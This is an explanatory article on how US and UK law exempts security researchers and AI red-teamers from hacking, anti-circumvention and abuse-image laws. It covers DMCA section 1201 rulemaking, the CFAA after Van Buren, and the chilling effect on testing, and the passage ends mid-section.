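# Legal exemptions for defenders in hacking, anti-circumvention and content laws, and what they mean for testing AI models

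## How can a law ban a technique and still allow defenders to use it?

Many laws are dual-use prohibitions, meaning that they ban an act, tool or material that serves both attack and defence. Many countries, for example, prohibit breaking the digital lock on software, entering a computer without permission and possessing illegal images. People also do these things to find a flaw before a criminal does, or to check that a safety filter works. A defender exemption is any rule that spares people who do the banned thing in order to protect others. The United States, the United Kingdom and parts of continental Europe have such exemptions, in different forms. Most of them predate the AI models that testers now attack to find faults, and for much of that work it is unsettled whether they apply.

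This problem is older than computers. A burglar and a locksmith use the same tools and movements to open a door without its key, so a ban on the technique applies to both. If the law excused anyone who claimed to be a locksmith, it would apply to hardly anyone. Legislators therefore look for another way to tell them apart. The Arizona Legislature's *Possession of burglary tools; master key; manipulation key; classification* forbids buying, selling, possessing or using a master key for motor vehicles, but exempts people who use one in their lawful business, including locksmiths, car dealers and lenders that finance vehicles.

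### What separates the locksmith from the burglar

A criminal offence usually requires an act and a mental state, and often a lack of permission. A law can use any of these to distinguish defenders from criminals. The Illinois General Assembly's *720 ILCS 5/19-2* makes having burglary tools a crime only if the person intends to enter a place and commit a felony or theft there. A jury may infer criminal intent from the mere possession of a bump key, a specially cut key that opens a common type of lock, unless the owner is a police employee or a licensed locksmith.

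The choice of who must prove the distinguishing fact matters as much as the choice of fact. Lawyers separate the burden of production, the duty to put some evidence before the court, from the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince it. A drug case shows how the two can fall on different sides. Juries convicted Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, doctors licensed to prescribe controlled substances, of distributing drugs unlawfully. Ruan received more than 20 years in prison and Kahn received 25. The statute makes it a crime to dispense such drugs knowingly or intentionally "except as authorized", and a prescription is authorised only if the doctor issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove only that the prescriptions fell outside that standard, or also that the doctors knew they did.

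In *Xiulu Ruan v. United States* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held that once a doctor accused of unlawful prescribing produces evidence of authorisation, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the conduct was unauthorised or meant it to be. The justices reasoned that people normally want doctors to prescribe, so the lack of authorisation is what makes the act wrongful. Where the boundary is vague and the penalties are severe, they said, a weak mental-state requirement leads to "overdeterrence", the punishment of useful conduct that is close to the line but still permitted. The government had proposed a test based on what a reasonable doctor would honestly attempt, and warned that bad doctors would otherwise escape by claiming odd views of their own authority. The Court accepted neither point. Its ruling interprets one drug statute and does not automatically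 apply to hacking or copyright laws that are worded differently, but the reasoning fits security testers about as well as it fits doctors.

British law on abuse imagery puts more of the burden of proof on the accused. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a thing "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not in force when the Act passed. A person charged has a defence if they "prove" that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. English courts usually take such wording to mean that the accused must show the defence is more likely true than not, though they have sometimes required the accused only to produce evidence for it. If the evidence about a tester's purpose is evenly balanced, a tester who has to prove that purpose will be convicted, but would be acquitted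 under the U.S. Supreme Court's rule because an even balance leaves a reasonable doubt.

### Six forms of exemption

Defender exemptions take six main forms. They differ in how sure a tester can be before acting that the exemption applies, and in whether they also block private lawsuits.

The simplest way is to define the offence narrowly, so that the defender's work falls outside the ban. US copyright law bans circumvention, which means getting past an access control without the copyright owner's authority. An access control is a technical measure, such as encryption or a password, that limits access to a copyrighted work. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the US Copyright Office concluded in its 2024 rulemaking that using jailbreak prompts is not circumvention. Where the wording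 is clear, a narrow definition is the best protection a tester can have, because the tester has no defence to plead or prove, and a company that sues under the same ban has no case either. But a narrow definition in one law doesn't protect testers under other laws, and unclear wording gives them little assurance until a court has interpreted it.

A purpose test keeps the act illegal in general but makes guilt depend on the reason for it, as the Illinois rule on burglary tools does. Testers know their own purpose in advance, but a jury has to infer it from circumstances such as what the tester kept, whom they told and whether they asked for money. How sure testers can be of protection therefore depends on how well their records show their purpose. They can still face most private claims, since a claim for breach of contract does not usually depend on motive.

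Most computer-crime laws depend instead on authorisation, meaning permission to use a computer or data. The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, according to its long title, aims to secure computer material against "unauthorised access or modification". A bank that hires a firm to break into the bank's own network has given permission, so the firm commits no offence of unauthorised access while it stays within the agreed scope. A written agreement gives the firm good legal certainty and a defence if the bank sues. It doesn't protect the firm from a lawsuit by a third party whose servers or data the test disturbs. The owner can also refuse permission, and the owner of a faulty system has a motive to do so. Even a willing owner may want a say in the results. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) warns that a vendor who works with researchers may steer the research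 in inappropriate ways. Private consent has no effect at all for some material, such as images of child abuse, which a company cannot give its staff permission to possess.

A law can ban a technique and still allow defenders to use it by letting the state license named persons. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) explains that the Act lets the government authorise chosen organisations, called authorised testers, to test whether AI models can produce illegal images. A licence gives its holder about as much advance certainty as the law can offer, but it gives none to anyone else. Vague conditions can undermine that certainty even for the holder. Ruan and Kahn both had licences, and both went to trial over what "the usual course of his professional practice" meant. A licence that lifts criminal liability also doesn't release its holder from contracts or copyright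 unless the legislature adds that.

A statutory defence with conditions is written into an Act, and the accused must raise it and sometimes prove it. The crime-prevention defence for abuse-image generators is one example. Police may have seized a tester's equipment, and a prosecutor may have brought charges, before the tester can argue the defence. How much certainty it gives beforehand depends on how specific the conditions are. A tester can plan to meet a precise condition, but the defence of "legitimate reason", which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* attaches to a new Scottish offence of possessing guidance on creating abuse images, leaves nearly everything to the court. A defence to a criminal charge also does not protect against a civil claim. An exemption from the ban itself, such as the American one for security research on protected software, also removes private claims that rest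 on that ban.

The last method is a non-enforcement policy, a prosecutor's published statement that certain conduct will not lead to charges. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* (2022) directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. Good-faith security research means testing done solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to make the devices or services and their users safer. Such a policy makes prosecution less likely but does not change the law, and a later administration can withdraw it as easily as the 2022 policy replaced one from 2014. It also does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue under the same Act.

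A single test can fall under several laws at once. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) treats computer fraud, copyright, anti-circumvention and contract as separate sources of risk, so an exemption from one does not remove the others. Companies can reduce some of the remaining risk by offering a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action over conduct that meets stated conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) points out that a company's promise protects researchers from civil but not criminal liability, whereas a prosecutor's policy covers criminal charges but not civil claims.

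### Two errors, one of them hard to see

An exemption can be too narrow, so that honest testers are deterred, or too wide, so that offenders use it to escape liability. Changing its scope reduces one error and increases the other. In *Burden of Proof* (2011), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow analyses the same trade-off for trials in general. He asks how strong the evidence should be before a court imposes liability, and describes a tension between "deterrence benefits and chilling costs". If courts demand less evidence, more would-be offenders hold back, but so do more people whose acts would have been harmless or useful.

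The gain from a wider exemption for defenders is roughly the amount of honest testing it brings about, multiplied by the value of that testing. The harm is roughly the number of offenders who escape prosecution or are encouraged by it, multiplied by the damage each does. Nobody has good figures for any of these, but the balance plausibly differs by subject. Abuse images injure real children and few people have a legitimate reason to handle them, which may be why Britain chose named licences there, while US prosecutors accepted a general definition for hacking that anyone can try to meet. Both governments recognised that an exemption can be too wide or too narrow. The U.S. Department of Justice cautioned that a claim of research is "not a free pass" and gave the example of someone who finds flaws in order to extort the owners of the devices. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum*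 (2025) says that existing law blocked companies from testing their own models for illegal output, or put them at significant legal risk if they did, so they could not tell when safeguards had failed.

The first error is usually called a chilling effect. People give up lawful or useful conduct because they fear legal trouble, whether or not a court would rule against them. Even a weak legal threat can deter them, because answering a lawyer's letter takes time and money.

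The effect is hard to measure because an abandoned study, unlike a prosecution, leaves no record. The fullest evidence so far comes from interviews. *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on interviews with 36 researchers in the UK or the US with experience of legal risk, and with eight lawyers and other professionals who had supported researchers. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. A summary of the study, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), describes people who dropped projects, avoided whole areas or kept quiet about what they had found. Some stockpiled undisclosed vulnerabilities, which made them targets for theft and bribery. One participant reported being offered a large sum for such a stockpile and for silence, and said they had turned it down.

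These researchers named contract law as a risk most often, ahead of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because ordinary testing often breaches a product's terms of service. This is a problem for anyone drafting exemptions, because few of the six forms cover contract claims. Pisaniello and colleagues also found that researchers doubted whether recent improvements would last, since many rest on informal decisions or non-binding guidance.

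Interviews of this kind show that the chilling effect exists and how it works, but they cannot measure its size, because the study sought out people who had already met legal risk. In *Under Pressure*, a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, Doe and Whittaker (2026) found that half of the respondents had received at least one legal threat, but most of those threatened did not retract or change their work. The chilling effect may therefore be milder than its critics suppose, or the result may only reflect that people who give up on work rarely fill in surveys about it. Less reassuringly, some researchers are undeterred because they have not assessed the risk themselves. According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, many academics do not consider legal risk at all, or assume that their university's ethics review has dealt with it.

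### Testing AI models

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the program on data. Outsiders can use a model through a company's service or by downloading its weights. Users of a service send requests to the company's computers under its terms of service, and the company can log what they do, limit how fast they do it or close their accounts. People who download the weights run the model on their own machines, where nobody can cut them off. They can also alter it, for example by retraining it until it no longer refuses anything. Questions about permission to enter a computer arise mainly with the service. A ban on certain material applies in both cases, so an illegal image is still illegal on the tester's own disk.

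Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before an adversary does. With AI models, this often involves writing jailbreaks. Testers look for security faults, but also for discrimination, inaccuracy and sexual images of real people made without consent. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that testing for these other problems may not count as "security" or "safety" research and so may fall outside the existing protections.

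A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can give real help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a network. Unlike red teaming, which tests whether the model's refusals hold, it tests what the model could do if they failed, so the evaluator may prefer a version with the refusals removed. A successful test can leave the evaluator with working attack code or hazardous instructions, which some laws restrict regardless of the reason for having them.

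The tester's relation to the developer also matters. In-house testers are the developer's employees, and commissioned testers work for an outside body under an agreement with the developer. Independent testers have neither arrangement and are usually covered only by the ordinary user terms, which may forbid the test. In-house and commissioned testers therefore have an advantage where the law depends on the owner's permission, but not where it bans the output. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes that knowingly prompting a model for certain kinds of content can be illegal in some jurisdictions even when the purpose is red teaming, particularly with systems that generate images or video.

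## How does US anti-circumvention law exempt security research?

The main American ban on breaking digital locks is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 because computers had made copyrighted works easy to copy. The ban affects security researchers because almost every modern device runs copyrighted software, and they often can't look for flaws in it without getting past a lock. Congress wrote permanent exemptions for them into the Act, with strict conditions, and the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary ones that last three years. Researchers have come to depend on one of these temporary exemptions.

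### A ban on the act and two bans on tools

Section 1201(a)(1) bans the act of circumventing access controls. The Congressional Research Service's *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2008) lists passwords, encryption and scrambling among the controls that the section protects.

A person can break this rule without copying anything, because circumventing the lock is itself the offence. According to *The Anti-Circumvention Rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, a guide by the law firm Stoel Rives, the House of Representatives' report on the Act compared circumvention to breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a book. The ban doesn't cover locks on works that are out of copyright, such as Shakespeare's plays.

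Courts have disagreed about whether section 1201 applies only where the access has some reasonable relationship to a right that copyright protects. The Federal Circuit held that it does in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute about garage-door openers. The Ninth Circuit refused to read that condition into the Act in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which concerned a program that played an online game automatically. A researcher who infringes no copyright therefore has a better argument in some courts than in others.

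Two further bans cover tools. Section 1201(a)(2) forbids making, importing or supplying a technology or service if its main purpose is to defeat access controls, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for that purpose. Section 1201(b) does the same for tools that defeat copy controls, which stop someone who already has access to a work from copying it. Anyone injured by a breach of these bans can sue. Anyone who breaks one wilfully and for financial gain can also be imprisoned for up to five years for a first offence.

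### The permanent exemptions

IT Law Wiki's *DMCA Exemptions to the Prohibition on Circumvention* lists several groups that Congress permanently exempted, including libraries, police officers and programmers who need to make one program work with another. Two of the permanent exemptions concern security.

Section 1201(g) covers encryption research. The Act defines this as finding and analysing flaws in the encryption applied to copyrighted works, in order to advance knowledge of encryption or help develop encryption products. A researcher must meet four conditions:

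- They obtained the encrypted copy of a published work lawfully.
- The circumvention is necessary for the research.
- They made a good-faith effort to get permission beforehand.
- The act does not infringe copyright or break any other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

A court deciding whether the exemption applies must also consider whether the researcher shared their findings in a way likely to advance the field or in a way that helped people infringe copyright or breach security. It must consider whether the researcher studies, works or has training in encryption, and whether and when they told the copyright owner what they had found.

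Some encryption research needs no exemption. As Digital Law Online explains, nobody holds copyright in a mathematical formula, so testing an algorithm is lawful as long as it is not protecting a copyrighted work at the time. Testing encryption developed for the US government is also lawful, as is research that the copyright owner has agreed to. The ban therefore does not affect most theoretical work on encryption and applies mainly to people who test products on the market.

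Section 1201(j) covers security testing, which means accessing a computer, system or network solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, with the authorisation of its owner or operator. The testing must not infringe copyright or break any other law. Here too, a court considers whether the tester used the results solely to promote the security of the owner or operator, or shared them directly with the developer. It also considers whether the tester used or stored the results in a way that did not help anyone infringe copyright or break another law.

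Both exemptions partly lift the ban on tools for defeating access controls. An encryption researcher may build such a tool for their own research and give it to a collaborator or to someone checking the results. A security tester may build and distribute one solely for permitted testing. Neither exemption lifts the ban on tools for defeating copy controls.

Researchers found these exemptions too narrow. The security testing exemption requires authorisation, but it is not always clear whose. Someone who buys a car can presumably authorise a test of it, but the manufacturer usually keeps the copyright in the car's software and may run the network the car connects to. The condition that research not break other laws also caused problems. The scope of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was disputed, so researchers who might have broken it could not be sure they were exempt from the anti-circumvention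 law either.

The security testing exemption favours people who tell only the owner or the developer what they find, but researchers publish their results so that others can check them and users can protect themselves, especially when a manufacturer has ignored a private report. The encryption research exemption puts self-taught researchers at a disadvantage because a court has to consider their training and employment.

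As early as 2000, the National Academies' *The Digital Dilemma* described circumvention as a "bread-and-butter work practice" in cryptology and security research, and noted that the companies distributing protected works rely on the same experts.

### Two disputes in 2001

The first well-known clash between security researchers and the anti-circumvention law began in September 2000, when the Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry group, challenged the public to remove the digital watermarks it planned to use against music copying. Edward Felten, a computer scientist then at Princeton University, took part with several colleagues. They reported that they had defeated the watermarks, turned down the chance of a cash prize because it would have required them to keep their work confidential, and prepared a paper for a conference in April 2001.

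An executive of the Recording Industry Association of America then wrote to Felten, warning that publishing the paper could expose the team to legal action under the DMCA. The team withdrew it. The association later said it had never intended to sue, and the researchers presented their work that August, about four months later than planned. They had meanwhile asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that publishing the paper was lawful, but the judge dismissed the case in November 2001, and no court ever decided whether the paper broke the law.

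In the second dispute, FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in July 2001 after he gave a talk at a hacker conference in Las Vegas about weaknesses in the protection of electronic books. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed the restrictions from books in Adobe's format. Prosecutors charged Sklyarov and ElcomSoft under section 1201(b) with trafficking in a circumvention tool, not with circumvention itself. They later agreed to drop the charges against Sklyarov, who testified at the company's trial. ElcomSoft's lawyers argued that it had not known its program was illegal in the United States, and a jury acquitted the company in December 2002.

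ElcomSoft was selling a product, so its case is less relevant to academic research than Felten's. But it showed that people who write circumvention software can face criminal charges even if they never use it to infringe copyright. The permanent exemptions for encryption research and security testing would not have helped ElcomSoft, because neither applies to section 1201(b).

The fear lasted for years. In 2005 J. Alex Halderman, then a graduate student at Princeton, found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG music CDs created security holes in customers' computers. He held back the findings for several weeks while he consulted lawyers about the DMCA, leaving customers exposed in the meantime.

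### The three-yearly rulemaking

Congress foresaw that the ban might block lawful uses it had not thought to exempt, so it created what the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, calls a "fail-safe" mechanism. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides whether to suspend the ban for particular classes of copyrighted works. The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office.

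People who want an exemption have to show that the ban is hurting lawful users. The Register recommends an exemption only if the evidence makes it more likely than not that, over the next three years, the ban will impair people's ability to make non-infringing uses of a class of works. The Act lists factors to weigh:

- whether the works are available for use, including for archives, preservation and education
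- how the ban affects criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research
- how circumvention would affect the market for the works or their value
- anything else the Librarian considers appropriate.

Whether a use is non-infringing usually depends on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of a copyrighted work without the owner's permission. The Act requires each exemption to cover a class of works, but the Office can narrow the class by specifying who may use the works and why, which is how the rule on copyrighted software came to include a test of the researcher's purpose.

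The rulemaking procedure, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), takes more than a year. People file petitions, and the Office groups the new proposals into classes. Supporters then submit evidence, opponents respond and supporters reply. Public hearings follow, and the Register of Copyrights consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, before making a recommendation. In the rulemaking that ended in 2024, the Office received 38 petitions to renew exemptions and 11 for new or wider ones, and 41 people from 19 groups spoke at three days of hearings.

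Until 2018, supporters of an existing exemption had to prove the case for it from scratch at each renewal. The Copyright Office now uses a shorter process. A petitioner swears, from personal knowledge, that people still need the exemption and that nothing important has changed since the Office first recommended it. One or two paragraphs of explanation are normally enough. The Office recommends renewal unless it receives "meaningful opposition", which means evidence, rather than speculation, that new legal or factual developments have made the old record unreliable. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*, Weinberg describes asking in August 2026 to renew an exemption that lets owners of 3D printers use other companies' materials. Nobody objected, and in October the Office announced that it intended to renew the exemption.

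The shorter process renews an exemption only as it is already worded. Anyone who wants to change even a phrase must file a separate petition and go through the full procedure. As a result, the wording of the security research exemption improved slowly after it was adopted.

### The security research exemption since 2015

Before 2015, the Librarian of Congress had granted two narrow exemptions for security work. The first, in 2006, followed the Sony BMG affair and covered copy protection on music CDs. The second, in 2010, covered video games on personal computers. Neither covered research on devices such as cars or insulin pumps.

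Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, was among those who asked for a general exemption. Green filed evidence in support of a proposed class that would have covered good-faith testing of computer programs, databases and devices. The rule that the Librarian adopted in 2015 was narrower. It covered computer programs only, on three kinds of device:

- devices designed mainly for individual consumers, and voting machines
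- motor vehicles that run on land
- implantable medical devices and their personal monitors, provided that no patient was using them or would use them.

The exemption applied only if the researcher had acquired the device lawfully and the research broke no other law. It did not take effect for another 12 months, a third of its term, except for voting machines.

The 2015 rule also introduced the definition of good-faith security research that still applies, with one change. The Justice Department later borrowed the definition for its policy on hacking charges. It includes the familiar conditions about sole purpose, avoiding harm and using the results primarily for safety. It also forbids researchers to use or keep the results in a way that helps anyone infringe copyright.

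This definition is broader than the one in the permanent exemption for security testing. A researcher who has bought a device doesn't need anyone's permission to test it. They may also publish what they find, as long as the main use of the results is to make devices or their users safer.

In the next cycle, Felten and Halderman asked the Office to remove many of the remaining limits, including the requirement that researchers acquire the device lawfully, the condition about other laws, the word "solely", and the requirement about how researchers use their results. A consultant who tests a product to make it safer, but also hopes the publicity will bring in customers, cannot be certain of meeting the "solely" requirement.

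The 2018 rule gave researchers part of what they wanted. TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, a document from a law clinic at the University of Colorado, reproduces its wording. The rule dropped the list of permitted devices, so researchers could test software on any device they had lawfully acquired, including industrial equipment and medical devices in use. They could also test a computer, system or network belonging to someone else if its owner or operator agreed. The rule no longer required a "controlled environment", as the 2015 definition had, but only an environment designed to avoid harm. This matters for equipment that a researcher cannot move into a laboratory, such as a building's heating system.

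The 2018 rule kept the condition that the research must not "violate any applicable law". If a test breached a state privacy law in some minor way, for example, the researcher lost the exemption and became liable under the DMCA as well, even if nobody enforced the privacy law. A manufacturer that wanted to sue only had to find some unrelated law that the researcher might have broken.

In 2021 the Librarian replaced this condition with a warning that research which qualifies for the exemption may still lead to liability under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that the exemption is no defence to such claims. Researchers no longer lose the exemption by breaking another law. This was probably the most useful of the changes for researchers, because it let them assess the copyright risk without first resolving every other legal question.

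The 2024 renewal did not change the exemption's wording. According to the Federal Register, nobody opposed the renewal, and one group of security and policy professionals wrote in support. The petitioners cited professors' research on voting machines, smartphones and devices used in the financial industry. In the same rulemaking, the Copyright Office refused to add an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*.

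The words "solely" and "primarily" still limit the exemption, and a researcher who was sued would probably have to prove that it applied. A program that runs only on a company's own servers is not on a device the researcher has acquired, so testing it under this exemption requires the operator's permission.

### Researchers may break the lock but not supply the tool

The security research exemption covers only the act of circumvention. The Librarian could not extend it to tools, however strong the evidence, because the U.S. Copyright Office notes that the Act gives no power to make exemptions from the bans on supplying them.

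In practice, a researcher can lawfully break the lock on a medical device but may be breaking the law by giving a colleague the program that did it. Skilled researchers can write their own programs, but others, such as a hospital technician who wants to check a published finding, may need one written by someone else. The ban covers making a tool as well as supplying it, so there is some doubt about whether a researcher can lawfully write a program even for a single exempt test.

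Publication is a harder case because a paper on a security flaw often includes code that demonstrates it, and readers can use that code to break the same lock. The permanent exemptions may cover some of this sharing, but only for researchers who meet their stricter conditions.

Green challenged these limits in 2016, when he and Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, sued the Justice Department. Green wanted to publish a book on security research that included code for getting past access controls, and Huang wanted to sell a device that could decrypt and alter digital video signals. They argued that section 1201 violated the constitutional right to free speech because code is a form of speech and the rulemaking held every three years lets officials decide who may speak.

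The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled twice in the case. In 2022 it declined to block enforcement against Green and Huang while the case continued. The government had by then said it did not think the Act prohibited Green's book. In August 2024, in *Green v. Department of Justice*, the court rejected the broader challenge. It held that section 1201 regulates conduct, not expression, that the plaintiffs had not shown enough unconstitutional applications to strike down the whole provision, and that the rulemaking is not a system for licensing speech. Researchers can still argue that the Act is unconstitutional as applied to their work, but they would have to do so one publication at a time. Green seems to have gained more from the government's concession about his book than from either ruling.

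### The case for narrow exemptions that expire

Rights holders have reasons to want narrow exemptions. Locks let them sell a digital work without losing control of it to the first buyer who copies it. The National Academies considered it reasonable for Congress to give owners an incentive to protect their own property instead of relying only on the police and the courts. Every exemption weakens that incentive a little. A company also can't easily tell whether the person who unlocked its software was a researcher or a pirate, and once a method of breaking the lock is public, both can use it.

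The argument for letting exemptions expire is that markets and technology change. An exemption may do no harm while the software has no value apart from the device it runs on, but it could reduce the manufacturer's sales if the manufacturer later sells that software separately. With a three-year limit, somebody has to confirm that the original reasons still hold, and the copyright owner gets a chance to show that they don't.

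Device makers also raise safety concerns. AdvaMed, a medical technology trade association, has objected to "unauthorized and unregulated repair companies" breaking into life-saving devices. The Copyright Office has generally replied that its rulemaking is about copyright, and that other regulators' rules still apply to anyone who uses an exemption.

A long dispute over repairing medical devices has tested these arguments. In 2021 the Librarian granted an exemption that lets independent companies get past locks on medical equipment to repair it. AdvaMed and another trade association sued in 2022. A district court dismissed the case, but the D.C. Circuit reinstated it in 2024. The appeals court held that exemptions are subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn agency decisions that are unreasonable or unlawful.

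The manufacturers then lost on the merits. In *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026), decided on 1 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exemption. The judges said that they were not deciding an infringement case. They asked only whether the Librarian had acted reasonably on the evidence, and went through the four factors that US law uses to assess fair use:

- On the purpose of the use, they accepted that repair companies use the software for something new, because its original purpose is to operate a working machine and they use it to fix a broken one.
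- On the nature of the work, they noted that the software is functional and not artistic.
- On the amount used, they found no developed argument that repairers used more than repair requires.
- On the market, they distinguished lost repair business from lost sales of the software itself, and held that copyright is not generally meant to prevent the former.

The manufacturers argued that some of the software is designed for repair and has its own market, so the independent companies would be using it for its original purpose. The court replied that the manufacturers had offered no evidence of this during the rulemaking.

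The ruling helps security researchers indirectly. Their exemption also depends on a judgment that the use is probably lawful, and they also use software in ways its makers did not intend. A court that reviews such judgments leniently is unlikely to overturn the exemption. But it would presumably be as lenient towards a decision to refuse or drop an exemption, so researchers could not count on the courts to restore it.

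The next round of renewals shows how much expiry matters. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, reports that AdvaMed responded to the renewal petitions with sworn statements from device executives that manufacturers license and sell repair software separately, the point the court had found unsupported. The Office decided that the statements "may cast uncertainty on the current reliability of the existing administrative record" and sent the exemption back for a full review, eight weeks after the manufacturers had lost in court.

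Rights holders see this as the system working as intended, because new evidence led to a new review. Repair companies have to defend the same exemption again, which security researchers have so far avoided. The argument for making the security research exemption expire seems weak, because finding a flaw in a device's software does not replace a sale of that software, and no rights holder objected in 2024. The three-year limit is still a problem for researchers, since a five-year project has to begin without any assurance that it will be lawful at the end.

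### The tenth rulemaking

The U.S. Copyright Office opened its tenth rulemaking in June 2026 and published a notice based on 43 renewal petitions on 28 October. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair. Gayed confirms that the Register intends to renew the exemption for good-faith security research.

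After the notice, renewal still requires the Register to make a formal recommendation and the Librarian to adopt it. These institutions may also change. Techdirt's *copyright office* page reports that in June 2026 the House passed a bill that would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office, transfer several powers to the Register and make the Register a presidential appointee. Critics fear the bill would make the Office more political.

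The current comment rounds cover ten classes of new, expanded or contested exemptions, not renewal of the security research exemption in its present form. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. Replies are due by 22 March 2027. Exemptions that the Librarian renews will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

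## Does US computer-fraud law protect researchers who test without permission?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has no exemption for research. Its only general exception is for law enforcement and intelligence agencies. People who test someone else's system without permission therefore depend on how courts interpret "authorization" and on prosecutors choosing not to charge them. Courts and prosecutors have both become more favourable to researchers since 2021. However, companies can still sue under other laws, and in July 2026 one company persuaded a judge to order the deletion of published research.

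### What the Act forbids

The provision that matters most to researchers makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to "exceed authorized access", and thereby obtain information. The first phrase applies to outsiders who have no permission to use the computer, and the second to insiders who are allowed to use it but obtain information in it that they are not entitled to. The ban originally protected only certain financial information, but Congress widened it to cover at least every computer connected to the internet.

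Good motives are no defence, so a researcher who breaks into a hospital's patient records to warn it about a flaw commits the same basic offence as someone who breaks in to steal them, though the thief would probably face a heavier sentence. A first offence is usually a misdemeanour, with up to a year in prison. It becomes a felony, with up to five years, if the person acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. Repeat offenders face up to 10 years. Other provisions cover damage, so a test that crashes a server can be a further offence.

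Victims can also sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards that sum. A company that paid consultants to check its systems for changes can therefore sometimes sue a researcher who made none.

The Act mainly affects tests of websites, online services and other people's networks. It is less of a problem for people who test a phone or router they own, since they can authorise the test themselves.

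### Van Buren and the "gates" test

For years, courts disagreed about whether using a computer for a forbidden purpose counts as exceeding authorised access. If it did, breaking an employer's computer policy or a website's terms of service could be a federal crime.

The U.S. Supreme Court settled most of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000, in what turned out to be an FBI operation. His login was valid, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

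The Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. The Act defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" brought in any limit on the circumstances of access, including limits in contracts and workplace rules. The majority held that "so" referred only to the method already mentioned in the definition, using a computer that the person may access. An employee who is allowed into Folder Y but not Folder X therefore breaks the Act by getting into Folder X, but not by opening Folder Y for a bad reason.

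The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular area within it. They cited the rules on private lawsuits, which define damage and loss as technological harm, such as corrupted files, and are poorly suited to cases where someone misuses information they were allowed to see. They also objected that the government's reading would have made criminals of people who check the news on a work computer. The dissenting justices thought that whether a person is "entitled" to information naturally depends on the circumstances.

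*Van Buren* left open which kinds of restriction make access unauthorized. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Berkeley, had urged the Court to require a technological barrier, such as a password. According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, the majority did not decide whether the test depends on such barriers. A footnote leaves open whether limits found only in contracts or policies also count. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, finds the footnote odd because most of the opinion points towards a technical test. It reports Kerr's suggestion that the footnote may have been a compromise to secure a six-justice majority.

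The gap matters for a common kind of flaw. Suppose a website shows a customer's invoice at an address ending in a number, and a researcher who changes the number sees someone else's invoice. No password protected the second invoice, but the company plainly did not mean to show it to the researcher. Andrew Auernheimer was convicted in 2012 over a similar technique, which he and another man had used to collect the email addresses of about 114,000 iPad owners from an AT&T website. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it never decided whether the access was unauthorised.

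*Van Buren* therefore helps researchers who violate rules on how a system may be used more than those who bypass its access controls. Testing whether an access control works usually requires trying to bypass it, and a researcher who succeeds has entered a part of the system that was closed to them.

### Researchers who break a website's terms

*Sandvig v. Barr*, decided a year before *Van Buren*, concerned research that didn't involve breaking into a system. A group of academics planned to create fictitious profiles on job websites to test whether the sites discriminate by race or sex. The sites' terms forbade false information, so the academics asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to rule that prosecuting them would violate their right to free speech.

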